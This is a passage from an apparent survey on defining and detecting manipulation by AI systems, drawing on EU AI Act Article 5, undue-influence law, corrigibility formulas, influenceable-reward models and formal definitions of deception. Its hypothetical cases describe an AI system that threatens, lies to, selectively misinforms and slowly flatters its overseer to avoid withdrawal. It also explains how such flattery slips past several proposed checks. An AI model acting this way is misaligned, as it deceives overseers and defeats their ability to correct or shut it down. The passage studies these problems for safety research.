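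1. The system uses subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially. The technique appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, and they decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
3. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

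Only the words about subliminal techniques concern perception. Typical examples are an image that flashes by too fast to notice and a spoken message masked by other sounds. Both reach the eyes or ears unnoticed, like the online shop's images in Bublitz and Merkel's example. The words "manipulative or deceptive" concern the method, the second condition concerns the decision, and the third concerns what follows from the decision.

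The Commission's first proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament had the others added. Without that change, the article would not have covered the false report in case 3, because the overseer consciously reads every word.

"Subliminal" is an awkward word even in the final text. Strictly, it covers only a small category of stimuli, those too brief or faint to notice. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes that EU law already banned such techniques in media advertising. A looser reading could cover any influence that people fail to notice, including the order of the items in a report. The Act's own explanatory text goes further and includes techniques that a person knows about but cannot resist. Prohibiting these is reasonable, but they hardly fit the phrase "beyond a person's consciousness".

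The European Commission published guidelines on the article in February 2025. Its notice, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), describes them as non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the guidelines extend the ban on subliminal techniques to those that affect people's values and opinions as well as their decisions. The Forum finds this criterion highly subjective and expects it to be hard to apply.

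The guidelines also interpret "purposefully" loosely. The article can apply even if the company behind the system never intended to manipulate anyone, which matters because a system can learn to manipulate from its training. The article may not apply if the effect was incidental and the company took suitable precautions. A chatbot that invents facts does not break the rule if the company has warned users that this can happen. Whether the false report in case 3 breaks the rule might therefore depend on why the system wrote it.

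The test in another provision of EU law, on unfair commercial practices, is how a practice would affect an average consumer. The guidelines acknowledge that this test may not help when an AI system tailors its messages to one person. The flattery in case 5, for example, might have little effect on an average reviewer, because the system chose it for this particular overseer.

The third condition makes the article much narrower than the law of undue influence. Suppose the system in case 4 is harmless despite its ten failures. It has misled the overseer but probably not caused significant harm, so the article would not apply. English law does not require a bad outcome, although Lord Nicholls observed that people rarely go to court without one.

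The ban in Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says on its page *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment. In that respect, the ban is more like the older doctrines than like a rule that a program could check.

### How well the legal method suits an overseer

Taken together, the legal doctrines have something to say about every improper message among the seven cases. The doctrines were made for contracts, gifts and wills, so they apply to an overseer's decision only by analogy:

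| Case | Closest legal ground | What a court would look for |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Threat | Duress | A threat to do something unlawful |
| 3. False report | Fraud | A statement known to be false and meant to be relied on |
| 4. Misleading selection | Fraud by concealment | An important fact deliberately held back |
| 5. Weeks of flattery | Presumed undue influence | Trust, and a decision that calls for explanation |

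Courts reach these results without first defining manipulation. They use several overlapping grounds, so an influence that falls outside one may fall under another, as Odorizzi's case shows. No philosophical theory of manipulation covers all four cases as easily.

The second and third rows are weakest on the state of mind that fraud requires, since nobody is sure what it would mean for an AI system to know that a report is false. The presumption of undue influence avoids this difficulty because it rests on facts that outsiders can check.

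The seven signs are easier to evade. They describe hurried persuasion, and the system in case 5 shows none of them. It approaches the overseer at her own desk during working hours and never rushes her. If engineers trained a system to avoid all seven signs but still rewarded it for approvals, they would probably get a system that patiently flatters its overseer.

Judges also rely on their sense of how people usually behave. In Rea v Rea, the trial judge listed eight circumstances that together pointed "inexorably" to coercion by the daughter. The Court of Appeal found each of the eight at least as consistent with gratitude or ordinary persuasion as with coercion. It upheld the will, partly because coercion within a family is inherently less likely than affection or persuasion. The court repeated an old illustration, that an animal seen in Regent's Park is more likely to be a dog than a lion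 unless somebody has left the lions' enclosure open at the zoo. Nobody has comparable experience of AI systems that gain from an overseer's approval, so a judge would not know how suspicious to be.

Both courts in that case had all the evidence and disagreed about it, so a program that tried to copy their method would have no agreed answer to copy. The proceedings also took six and a half years, from July 2017 to February 2024, and included two trials. A court can still award a house to the right person after that long, but it cannot undo what an unsafe AI system did in the meantime.

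## Can the test be what the person would otherwise have decided?

One condition in Article 5 of the EU AI Act is that people make a decision they would not otherwise have made. A court can hear witnesses about that, but researchers who want to build a similar condition into an AI system have to define "otherwise" exactly. They need a baseline and a way to measure how far the influenced person's mind has moved from it. The baseline for a threat was the recipient's situation, whereas here it is a belief, decision or set of values.

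The approach is attractive because it requires only a prediction of what the overseer would have thought. Nobody has to judge the message itself or decide which emotions suit the occasion. Researchers have mainly considered two baselines: what she would want if the AI system had done nothing, and what she would conclude after ideal reflection.

### If the AI system had done nothing

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a formula based on silence in 2024. He was trying to define corrigibility, the property of an AI system that helps people to correct it or switch it off. In his formula, a system is corrigible to the extent that it gives a person power without changing her values:

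corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim( P(V | π), P(V | π₀) )

π is the system's policy, the rule by which it acts in every situation, and π₀ is the policy of doing nothing. V stands for the person's values, and P(V | π) is the probability distribution over the values she might have if the system follows π. "Sim" measures how similar two distributions are, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). A person has power, roughly, if her actions bring about what she values, and empowerment is how much more power she has under π than under π₀. Harms added the second factor because a system that pursued only empowerment would replace her values whenever that gave her more power.

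One similarity function he suggests is e⁻ᴰ, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that an overseer left to herself would value caution above speed. The system spends a month discussing the history of philosophy with her, fairly and at her own pace, and the chance falls to 0.6. Then

D = 0.6 ln(0.6 ÷ 0.8) + 0.4 ln(0.4 ÷ 0.2) ≈ 0.105

and the similarity is about 0.90, so the discussions cost the system a tenth of its score. A month of flattery that moved her equally far would cost exactly the same. Empowerment need not separate the two either, because a flattered overseer may be just as able to get what she now wants.

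Harms admitted that his measure would discourage even benign conversation about the history of philosophy, and wrote that he knew of no better one. A reader pointed out that such a system could not defend a person against manipulation by others, since it has to keep her values as they would have been if it had said nothing. Harms agreed, and thought the system might even have to manipulate her itself, to reproduce the influence that other people would have had in its absence.

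It is also hard to imagine an AI system staying silent for long, because its overseer would soon replace it. The replacement might change her values, and the original system would then score best by changing them in the same way. Harms partially fixed this by shortening the comparison, asking what the person would value if the system, which otherwise acts normally, froze for one minute. That would let the system build defences against manipulators when she asks for them.

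But a short comparison barely detects slow change. A month at work contains about 10,000 minutes. Suppose flattery lowers the overseer's 0.8 to 0.6 in equal steps, one a minute, and each comparison starts from the value she has already reached. The product of all 10,000 similarities is about 0.99999, so the penalty is almost zero and the measure would miss the slow flattery of case 5.

In 2025 Harms reported a worse error in the other half of the formula, the definition of power. It could reward a system for making the world as bad as possible by most people's standards. He now recommends the formalism only as a cautionary tale, but he has kept its aim. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes AI models whose overriding objective is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control them. It lists deference without deception or manipulation among the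 traits to train for, so whoever prepares the training examples has to recognise manipulation. Harms had already said that he trusted people to recognise it in concrete cases more than he trusted any equation.

### Facts, plans and values

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI systems modelled on the human brain, thought that Harms had understated the problem. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), he objected that even plain, true information can change what a person wants. For example, the overseer in case 6 may want to keep the system until its honest report tells her about the failed tests. If a test for manipulation counts that as a change in what she wants, it penalises the report just as it would penalise a drug with the same effect.

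Harms replied in the comments that he had meant terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake, not plans. His measure would let an AI system change his plan to go to a store by telling him that it is closed. It would not let the system change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. He also described taking a detour on his way home from work because an accident had closed the road. His route changed, but he still wanted to get home. Byrnes then added a note to his post saying that his objection might be overstated, though he still did not know how to give the kind of AI he studies such an abstract motive.

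The reply clears the honest report, but it also clears the false report in case 3, because that report too changes the overseer's plan without changing her values. Harms's formula could detect that lie only through the overseer's loss of power, since she gets less of what she wants if she keeps an unsafe system by mistake. A lie that led her to the right decision would cause no such loss, so the formula would not detect it.

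The stories about pigs could also be true. Harms accepts this, and says he is worried about an AI that warps his values by telling him a series of facts. Yet someone who had never thought about farming might be glad to learn those facts. It can also be hard to tell a change in values from a change in plans. If an overseer becomes more cautious after reading about accidents, she may care more about safety, or she may only have a better estimate of the danger.

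Another commenter on Byrnes's post proposes that an AI system need only be honest when it changes someone's predictions, but should get explicit consent before it changes their preferences. The commenter enjoys burgers more than salads and would probably let an AI reverse that, but wants it to ask first. This rule would allow the stories about pigs for people who choose to hear them. But it is again hard to decide what a person has agreed to, especially when she cannot know beforehand how the stories will affect her.

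### What she would conclude after ideal reflection

The second baseline leaves more room for learning. Byrnes describes it as what a person would eventually work out on her own, given infinite time and good circumstances. By this test, an AI system is giving counsel if it moves her towards that conclusion and manipulating her if it moves her away from it. A discussion of philosophy is therefore acceptable if it brings her closer.

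Byrnes thinks the idea is worth considering but lists several doubts, which he says he has not thought through. Infinite time might drive a person mad, and then someone would have to choose an earlier stopping point. Reflection might not reach a definite result, or might reach one that nobody would be happy with, and he wonders how many people it would lead to true beliefs. He also asks whether an AI system that followed this baseline would still accept correction now. If it were sure that a wiser overseer would keep it running, it would have a reason to resist when the actual overseer tried to shut it down.

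The order in which someone meets new ideas may also affect what she eventually decides. A commenter summarised, with low confidence, a proposal from the Alignment Research Center that tries to allow for this. The AI system considers the person's long-term future selves that would result from each possible action, and takes an action only if those selves, on the whole, approve of it. Suppose an irresistible advertisement would make a person want the world filled with paperclips. The self who saw it might approve, but most of the others would be appalled after hearing an honest account of what happened in that future, so the system would not show the advertisement.

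The commenter's other example is less reassuring. One experience would make someone care one unit more about cats relative to dogs, and no experience would have the opposite effect. If the selves who have the experience and those who never do count equally, the system should aim for a shift of half a unit. If the experience is strange and hard to arrange, the selves who have it might deserve less weight, and the shift would be smaller. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides how much the person should come to care about cats.

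Another suggestion in the same discussion is based on the person's present trust in her own later opinions. It adapts a principle of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, by which an overseer who knew that she would be 90% confident tomorrow, after reading the file, should be 90% confident already. The principle fails if she expects to be drunk tomorrow, or expects someone to have confused her. The commenter calls a change of mind "legitimate" if the principle holds for it. On this account, many people refuse heroin, although they know that they would want more of it afterwards, because they do not trust that change. An AI system could perhaps learn to predict where a slow, trustworthy process of deliberation would lead. But the commenter expects any account of legitimacy to be as complex as human values. The test may also fail if the overseer has come to trust a flatterer, because she may then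 trust the opinions he will lead her to form.

### Three messages measured against two baselines

Even if both baselines were well defined, comparing outcomes would give strange verdicts. Suppose an AI system advises an overseer on whether to approve a new program, which is safe. She knows little about the program, so if the adviser stays silent, the chance that she approves it is 0.3. If she reflected fully with all the records in front of her, the chance would be 0.9. The adviser could send her an honest report of the whole record, a misleading report that mentions only the few failures, or a fabricated safety certificate.

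| Message | Chance that she approves | Distance from silence | Distance from reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Misleading report | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Invented certificate | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |

The misleading report looks mildest when compared with what the overseer would have decided if told nothing, because she was already close to the wrong answer and the report moved her only a little further. If the comparison is instead with what she would have decided after reflection, the invented certificate looks best, even better than the honest report.

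Choosing another baseline would not help. If the honest report were slightly clearer, it too might bring the chance to 0.9. Any measure that depends only on her decision would then give the report and the forged certificate the same score, because it ignores the means, which are the only difference between them. An overseer whose adviser lies whenever it expects the lie to help must also rely on the adviser's judgement about which answer is right, although her job is to check that judgement.

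The test could compare everything the overseer believes, and not just her decision, with what she would believe after full reflection. The forgery leaves her with a false belief about a certificate, but reflection alone could not tell her whether the certificate is genuine. She would need the records, and comparing her belief with the records is a content-based test for truth. The wider comparison would still accept a secret drug that gave her exactly the beliefs reflection would have given her, though the sensory-channel rule at least prohibits such a drug.

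### Which of her preferences should count?

Both baselines treat one version of a person as the authority on what she should want. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine how to choose that version. In their example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant can follow the earlier Alice or the later one.

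They study such cases by extending a standard model, the Markov decision process, in which a system takes actions that move it between states, with the goal of getting as much reward as possible. Their version adds θ, the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates events, including her beliefs and emotions. The same action can earn different rewards depending on which θ is used to evaluate it.

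In their main example, an AI system can expose a man, Bob, to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his natural state if it stops. The natural Bob rates exposure at −100 and the converted Bob rates it at +100. If the system adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step, and doing nothing counts as zero, its total is −100 after one exposure, 0 after two and +100 after three. Over any period longer than two steps, the system therefore gets the highest total by converting him. No policy is best for both Bobs, because the natural Bob would want the system never to expose him and the converted Bob would want it always to.

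Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose ratings count:

| Whose ratings count | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Her final self's | Ignores the objections of every earlier self |
| Her initial self's | Can lock in her first preferences |
| Those she would have had without the AI | Gives up improvements the AI could bring, and can still reward unwelcome influence |
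| Her own at each moment, provided the AI does not alter how they develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Her present self's, looking just one step ahead | Still rewards clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Those of one self that somebody picks as correct | Somebody has to pick |
| Those of every possible self, all of whom must rate the AI at least as highly as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

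The silence baseline appears twice, in the ratings the person would have had without the AI and in the ban on altering how those ratings develop. Ideal reflection is one way to pick the correct self. The researchers also use the silence baseline to define influence. A system influences someone if her evaluations develop differently than they would have if it had done nothing. They don't conclude that all influence is bad, since people use tutoring programs and therapy chatbots in order to change.

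The last row of the table is their own attempt to allow good influence without defining it. In symbols, a policy π is acceptable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ that the person could reach,

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as θ would rate it. For Bob, only inaction passes. For an overseer, the condition could prohibit even the honest report in case 6. Weeks of flattery might produce a version of her who would rather not hear about failed tests, and that version would prefer silence to the report. Her objection would be enough to rule the report out, even if nobody ever flattered the real overseer.

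Carroll and colleagues also point out that changing the story in an example can reverse people's verdict even when the mathematics stays the same. Suppose that, instead of showing Bob conspiracy theories, the system coaxes him into exercise, which he hates until he gets used to it. The states, actions and ratings could all match the original, yet many people would now approve. The model includes how Bob rates the change before and after it happens, but not whether good arguments produced it. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people usually manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of which self should count.

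### Keeping her options open

If nobody can say which preferences deserve authority, an AI system might instead protect a person's ability to go on choosing. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, define agency as the future availability of options and freedoms that lead to well-being. They score it by adding up the goals open to a person at time t:

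Fₜ = Σ f(gᵢ,ₜ)

The function f depends on how much a goal would contribute to a person's well-being and how able she is to achieve it. In a plain sum, a large gain in one goal can offset the loss of another. To prevent this, a penalty factor ζ multiplies the new value of any goal that has lost value. Under this proposal, an AI system should choose actions by adding the resulting score to its estimate of how people would evaluate those actions.

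The size of ζ is unspecified, so suppose it is −5 and multiplies the new value of any goal that an action sets back. An overseer has two goals worth 10 each, for a total of 20. An action that raises one to 25 and cuts the other to 4 brings the plain sum to 29. With the penalty, the score is 25 − (5 × 4) = 5, which is below 20, so the system should not act. But if the action destroys the second goal, its new value is 0 and so is the penalty. The score is then 25, which is above 20, so the system should act. Taken literally, the formula penalizes damaging a goal but not destroying it. A penalty based on how much value the goal has lost would fix this.

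Mitelut and colleagues simulate a slower kind of loss. A simulated person chooses 10,000 times among four options with equal average rewards, while the value of each option to that person drifts at random. Without an AI system, the person keeps choosing all four at similar rates. The researchers then add a system that recommends whichever option it rates most valuable to the person and slightly raises that option's value each time. This nudge is 1/200 the size of the random drift, but the person ends up almost always choosing the recommended option. The system is truthful and has accurate information about the person's values. When the researchers put a hard limit on how far it can shift those values, the person keeps choosing the other options too. The researchers call this result trivial.

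The simulation shows that a small push in a constant direction can outweigh much larger random ones. It provides little evidence of how strongly real recommendations affect people, because the researchers built the push into the model. Still, it compares whole histories with and without the AI system, so it can detect gradual change that a minute-by-minute comparison would miss.

Counting options also works better against coercion than against manipulation, as Raz's distinction suggests. The threat in case 2 removes an option, but a flattered overseer can still withdraw the system. The researchers could answer that flattery makes her less able to achieve the goal of running a safe system, but they would need to explain how it impairs her judgement.

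It is also unclear who should do the scoring. Mitelut and colleagues argue that people are bad at noticing a loss of agency, and that AI systems must increasingly evaluate it for them. As a practical first step, they suggest that a system check its recommendations against basic human rights. This is awkward for an overseer, because the system would be judging its own influence when that influence is in doubt.

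### Limits on overall impact

Byrnes argues that limiting an AI system's overall effect on the world, as some researchers propose, would not separate manipulation from counsel. Changing someone's goals tends to have large consequences, but counsel and manipulation both do this, and a plain fact can have a very large effect. Suppose an honest report leads the overseer to withdraw a system that a whole hospital relies on, while flattery would have kept it running as before. The flattery would have had less impact than the honest report.

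One version of the idea, attainable utility preservation, penalises an action according to how much it changes the system's ability to achieve a range of other goals. A system that is switched off can achieve very little, so an honest report that got it switched off could incur a heavy penalty, while flattery that kept it running could incur hardly any.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses an extended version of attainable utility preservation but does not rely on it alone. Nayebi studies the off-switch game, a simple model in which an AI system can accept or avoid being switched off. The system has five scores: deference, keeping the switch within people's reach, truthfulness, low impact and its task. They are weighted so that no gain on a lower-ranked score can make up for a loss on a higher-ranked one. Nayebi offers proofs that such a system is corrigible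 in the game, including when it acts over several steps and can observe only part of what is going on.

With a separate score for truthfulness, a system can reject the invented certificate without predicting what the overseer would otherwise have decided. What else the score excludes depends on what counts as truthful. If it penalises only false statements, the selective report in case 4 and the sincere-sounding compliments in case 5 both pass. The score for low impact would be unlikely to stop them either, because both help to keep things as they were, with the system in service.

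## Can the test be what the influencer is aiming at?

A forged certificate and an honest report can lead to the same decision, and the most obvious difference between them is what the sender was trying to do. Courts already consider people's aims when they distinguish fraud from an honest mistake. To apply this test to an AI system, researchers first have to explain what it means for software to aim at something, and then how an outsider could find out what it is aiming at.

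### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, found that notions of manipulation depend on four features, and reviewed ways to measure each of them:

| Feature | Rough meaning | Possible measurement | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Changing the person raises the system's reward in training | Trace the paths in a causal diagram | Harmless systems have such incentives too |
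| Intent | The system in effect plans how its behaviour will serve some objective | Change what its actions achieve and see whether it adapts | Nobody agrees on a measure |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her | Ask her | She may be wrong, and the question may suggest the answer |
| Harm | She would have been better off otherwise | Compare with a baseline | Someone has to judge what is better |

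An incentive exists wherever a path of arrows leads from the system's action, through some fact about the person, to the system's reward. In case 5, a path runs from the compliments to the overseer's fondness for the system, then to her decision, and then to the reward for staying in service. But in case 6 a path runs from the honest report through her beliefs to the same reward, so the diagram shows an incentive in both cases. Carroll and colleagues mention a program that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises. The program has an incentive to change what the student believes, and it would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive.

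Systems also do not always act on their incentives, because they may lack the data, training or capacity. A condition about intent picks out the systems that reliably do, and it excludes accidents, such as a manipulative message that a system sends at random while exploring what earns a reward. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses intent in this sense to explain the word "purposefully" in Article 5.

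Engineers could test for intent by retraining the flatterer in case 5 with simulated overseers whose decisions do not depend on their mood. If the compliments disappeared, the system had probably been using them to win approval. If they continued, it may have picked up the habit from text that people wrote. Other tests require access to the system's model of the world, which engineers often cannot read. Even if they could, the system might not represent a person's beliefs and preferences separately, so its planning might not look like planning to influence anyone.

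*Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, by Ward, Everitt, Benthall and colleagues, describes manipulation as intentional and covert influence. Chris Lakin objected in a comment that covertness varies from person to person. One of the paper's authors replied that nobody had trained recommender systems either to be covert or to avoid it, so they may use covert means if those are the easiest route to reward. The author used "covert" to mean, roughly, bypassing a person's rational deliberation. The author also doubted that Lakin's alternative, a definition based on Markov blankets, would avoid the problem. Someone would still have to draw the boundary so that only some of what enters through the eyes and ears bypasses it.

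Lakin's point does show that no list of covert techniques will suit everyone, but whether influence is covert in a particular case can still be a matter of fact. A colleague could find out whether this overseer knows that the report omits ten failures by asking her. It is less clear how much she has to know for the influence not to be covert. Carroll and colleagues say that people may not know how a system decides, how it was trained or even that it is running, and that it is unclear which of these matters.

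They think influence a person knows about is persuasion if she accepts it and coercion if she does not. The father's guilt trip would then be "coercion" if his daughter sees through it, resents it and comes anyway, though that word seems too strong.

Manipulation may not require harm. Changing the default on organ donor forms greatly increases registrations, because people tend to leave defaults alone. Some would call this beneficial manipulation, and others would say it harms people by bypassing their judgement.

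Definitions from 2026 still refer to aims. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as influencing someone's decision by deliberately circumventing or weakening their capacity to reason. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines it as covert steering towards an objective that is hidden from the user. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulation in longer conversations, has a category for covert strategic intentions, which includes feigned agreement and concessions that lower the user's guard.

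In an experiment, researchers can know a model's aim because they set it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes earlier work by Sabour and others in which chatbots with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions without being told which tactics to use. This is a good reason to look at aims as well as forbidden tactics. But *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* measures the effects of manipulation by how far people's beliefs shift, and an honest report shifts beliefs too. Outside the laboratory, the overseer is also not told the system's objective.

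Some influence may have no aim behind it. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* argues for a wider view of digital influence that also recognises influence without intention.

### Deception, clause by clause

Deception is narrower than manipulation and easier to define formally. Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli gave a definition in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, which Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate. A sender S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if:

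1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T has a false belief about φ.
3. S does not believe φ.

Belief and intention are defined here only by behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. An agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another, so it would be willing to switch if the outcome were guaranteed under the other policy too.

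Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a game between two armies. The first is strong with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only it knows which. It gains 2 points if the second army does not attack, and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. The second army wants to attack only a weak opponent, so it attacks whenever it sees a retreat. A weak army earns 1 point if it retreats and 2 if it bluffs by defending, so it bluffs.

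All three clauses then hold for φ = "the first army is strong". The second army holds back as though it had seen that the first army was strong, which is false. The first army intended this, because it would have retreated and earned 3 points if it had been sure of peace. The first army also does not believe that it is strong, since it would defend whether it was strong or weak.

In case 3, φ is "the system passed the safety test":

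- Clause 1 holds if the system lied to stay in service. Had its place been secure whatever it reported, it would have had no reason to prefer the false report to a true one.
- Clause 2 holds because the overseer keeps the system as though she had seen it pass, and would have withdrawn it if she had seen it fail.
- Clause 3 depends on how the false report came about. If the system misread a log, and would have reported a failure had it read the log correctly, then it believes φ and has made an honest mistake. If it writes "passed" whatever the log shows, it does not believe φ.

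Clause 3 therefore covers a system that never looked at the log. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which urges caution about describing AI models in terms of human intentions, sets a stricter condition for deception. The agent must mislead another while privately maintaining an accurate picture of the facts, which a system that writes "passed" without looking doesn't have. The stricter condition is probably closer to what people mean by a lie, but the looser one is more useful to an overseer, who is misled just as badly when the system hasn't checked.

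### Why the selective report is harder

None of the three clauses requires a false statement. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep a traveller off a plane and truthfully tells them about recent crashes. In case 4, φ is "the system has failed no tests". The overseer acts as though φ were true, φ is false, the system does not believe φ, and the system left out the failures in order to stay in service. The system has therefore deceived her under the formal definition, even though all twenty of its sentences were true.

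The difficulty is finding φ. In case 3 the report contains the false sentence, and a program could compare it with the log. In case 4 the false proposition appears nowhere in the report. If φ is any one of the twenty results, the overseer's belief is true and the check finds nothing. Someone must supply φ to Sahbane and colleagues' algorithm, so a checker would have to guess what each reader will conclude from what the report omits.

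The guess can be harder still. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical official who relies on an AI system for advice. When the official asks for the evidence against a claim, the system supplies the weakest counterarguments available. The official has now heard from both sides and may be right about every individual fact, and is wrong only in believing that the other side has no better arguments.

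A definition based on behaviour can also attribute beliefs too readily. Suppose the overseer suspects that the report is selective and has no idea whether the system failed any tests, but keeps the system because she has no evidence against it. She acts just as she would if she had seen a clean record, and she would withdraw the system if she saw the failures. The definition therefore implies that she believes the record is clean, though she would say that she doesn't know.

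Testing for intention also requires a comparison. Sahbane and colleagues' check compares the system's policy with a reference policy that someone has to provide. For the armies, the honest alternative was obvious. In case 4, the system passed thirty of its forty tests and reported only twenty of those passes. The honest alternative could be the full list of forty results, a one-line total or a page on the most serious failures, and choosing among these requires deciding what a fair summary contains. Under the definition, a system that fills a single page with passes only because they came first in the file does not intend to win her approval, since it would have sent the same page if its place had been secure.

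### Fanatics and yes-men

An alternative to catching each deceptive message is to make sure that the system gains nothing by changing people. Stuart Armstrong's *Optimisation in manipulating humans* describes an AI system that is meant to satisfy human preferences but can also alter them, for example with drugs or extreme propaganda. Its best plan may be to give people preferences that are easy to satisfy.

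Suppose the system could earn 10 points by serving an overseer who cares only about speed, and 8 by serving one who cares only about caution. It would turn its overseer into what Armstrong calls an engineered fanatic, devoted to speed. He hoped to detect this by changing the scale. If engineers doubled all the points for caution, serving a cautious overseer would earn 16, and the system would make her a fanatic for caution instead. A system that could not change her would serve whatever she already cared about, regardless of the doubling. So if her final values depend heavily on an arbitrary detail of the scoring, the system is probably manipulating her.

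Armstrong then found a kind of manipulation that this test would miss. The system might turn the overseer into a yes-man, who agrees to anything it suggests. A yes-man is useful under almost any scoring, so the system would produce one both before and after the change of scale, and the engineers would see no difference. This is the more plausible danger in case 5, since weeks of praise seem more likely to make the overseer agreeable than to give her a new passion.

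### Ignoring what comes through the person

Engineers can remove an incentive by changing what counts toward a system's score. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and deliberate influence can easily harm it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Under their proposal, the system may affect the delicate part, but its score excludes anything it gains by doing so.

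Write U for the total reward, a for the action under consideration, Z(a) for how the person would develop if the system took that action, and Z(ā) for how she would develop under some default action ā. In simplified form,

ordinary score = U( a, Z(a) )

path-specific score = U( a, Z(ā) )

The path-specific score is the reward the action would earn if the person developed as she would have under the default. Suppose a recommender can choose between two options. Option A earns 6 directly and another 4 by shifting the user's tastes, and option B earns 7 directly.

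| Option | Earned directly | Earned by shifting tastes | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

An ordinary optimiser picks A, by 10 to 7. The path-specific one picks B, by 7 to 6.

This differs from Max Harms's formula, which penalises change. A system that loses points whenever a person's values depart from a baseline has an incentive to stop them from developing new interests. *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* describes this as the difference between trying not to influence someone and not trying to influence them. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the second attitude with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path. The robot can take the long path for a reward of 1, or push the person into a river and take the short path for a reward of 10. An ordinary optimiser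 pushes the person. A path-specific optimiser scores its options as though the person will stay where they are, so it takes the long path rather than pushing them. It would still take the short path if the person fell in by accident.

The method does not prevent unintended influence. Suppose the example had an option C, which earns 8 directly and happens to shift the user's tastes exactly as A does. The path-specific system would pick C, and the user would end up with the same tastes as under A, even though the system was not aiming at the shift.

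Farquhar and colleagues found something similar in a simulation of recommender systems with ten types of user and ten types of article. The simulation assumed that users become more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific scoring slowed the drift in users' tastes with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it, because an accurate recommender keeps showing people what they already like. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The researchers therefore say that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that influence without an aim is unlikely to damage it. They compare such a part to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand influence from many directions, but accept that stability is hard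 to prove.

Engineers also need an estimate of how the person would have developed under the default. Experiments alone cannot in general reveal this beyond a single step, so engineers have to simulate a trustworthy default policy, assume a rule for how tastes usually drift, or calculate as if her tastes will stay as they are today. These are the same baselines as before, but a poor one does less damage here because the system gains nothing by holding her to it.

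In case 5, the method would treat the overseer's fondness for the system as delicate, so the system would gain nothing by increasing it with compliments. A report is harder to handle because it is supposed to change her beliefs. If the method treats those as delicate too, the system has no reason to inform her.

Sahbane and colleagues built a small game in which this happens. An adviser sees a number (0, 1 or 2), and another player has to bet on it. The adviser earns points when the player bets correctly, except that in one round out of ten it can earn more from a particular wrong bet. With the path-specific method, the adviser never lied on purpose, but it did not learn to tell the truth either, since it could earn points only by influencing the bet. The researchers' own method, shielding, accepts each new policy only if it passes a check for deception. With shielding, the adviser learned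 to report the number honestly every time. But the check covered every possible situation in a one-round game, with φ given in advance, and the researchers warn that this may be impractical for larger problems.

### Can a teacher be indifferent?

Steven Byrnes makes a broader objection in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He likes the idea of an AI system that provides relevant information and does not care what people end up wanting, and he thinks it fits ordinary intuitions about manipulation well. But he believes the most important use of advanced AI will be to discover important truths and explain them to people. To explain something new and counterintuitive, a system has to notice where the listener is confused, try another example and check whether it worked. That means aiming to change her beliefs. Since what people want depends partly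 on what they believe, the system is also indirectly aiming to change what she wants.

One commenter replied that the system could aim for the overseer to fully understand the evidence and arguments, without aiming at any particular conclusion. If it had found strong evidence that another AI system was dangerous, it would make sure that she understood that evidence. If she still dismissed it because of some bias, the system would not try to work around the bias.

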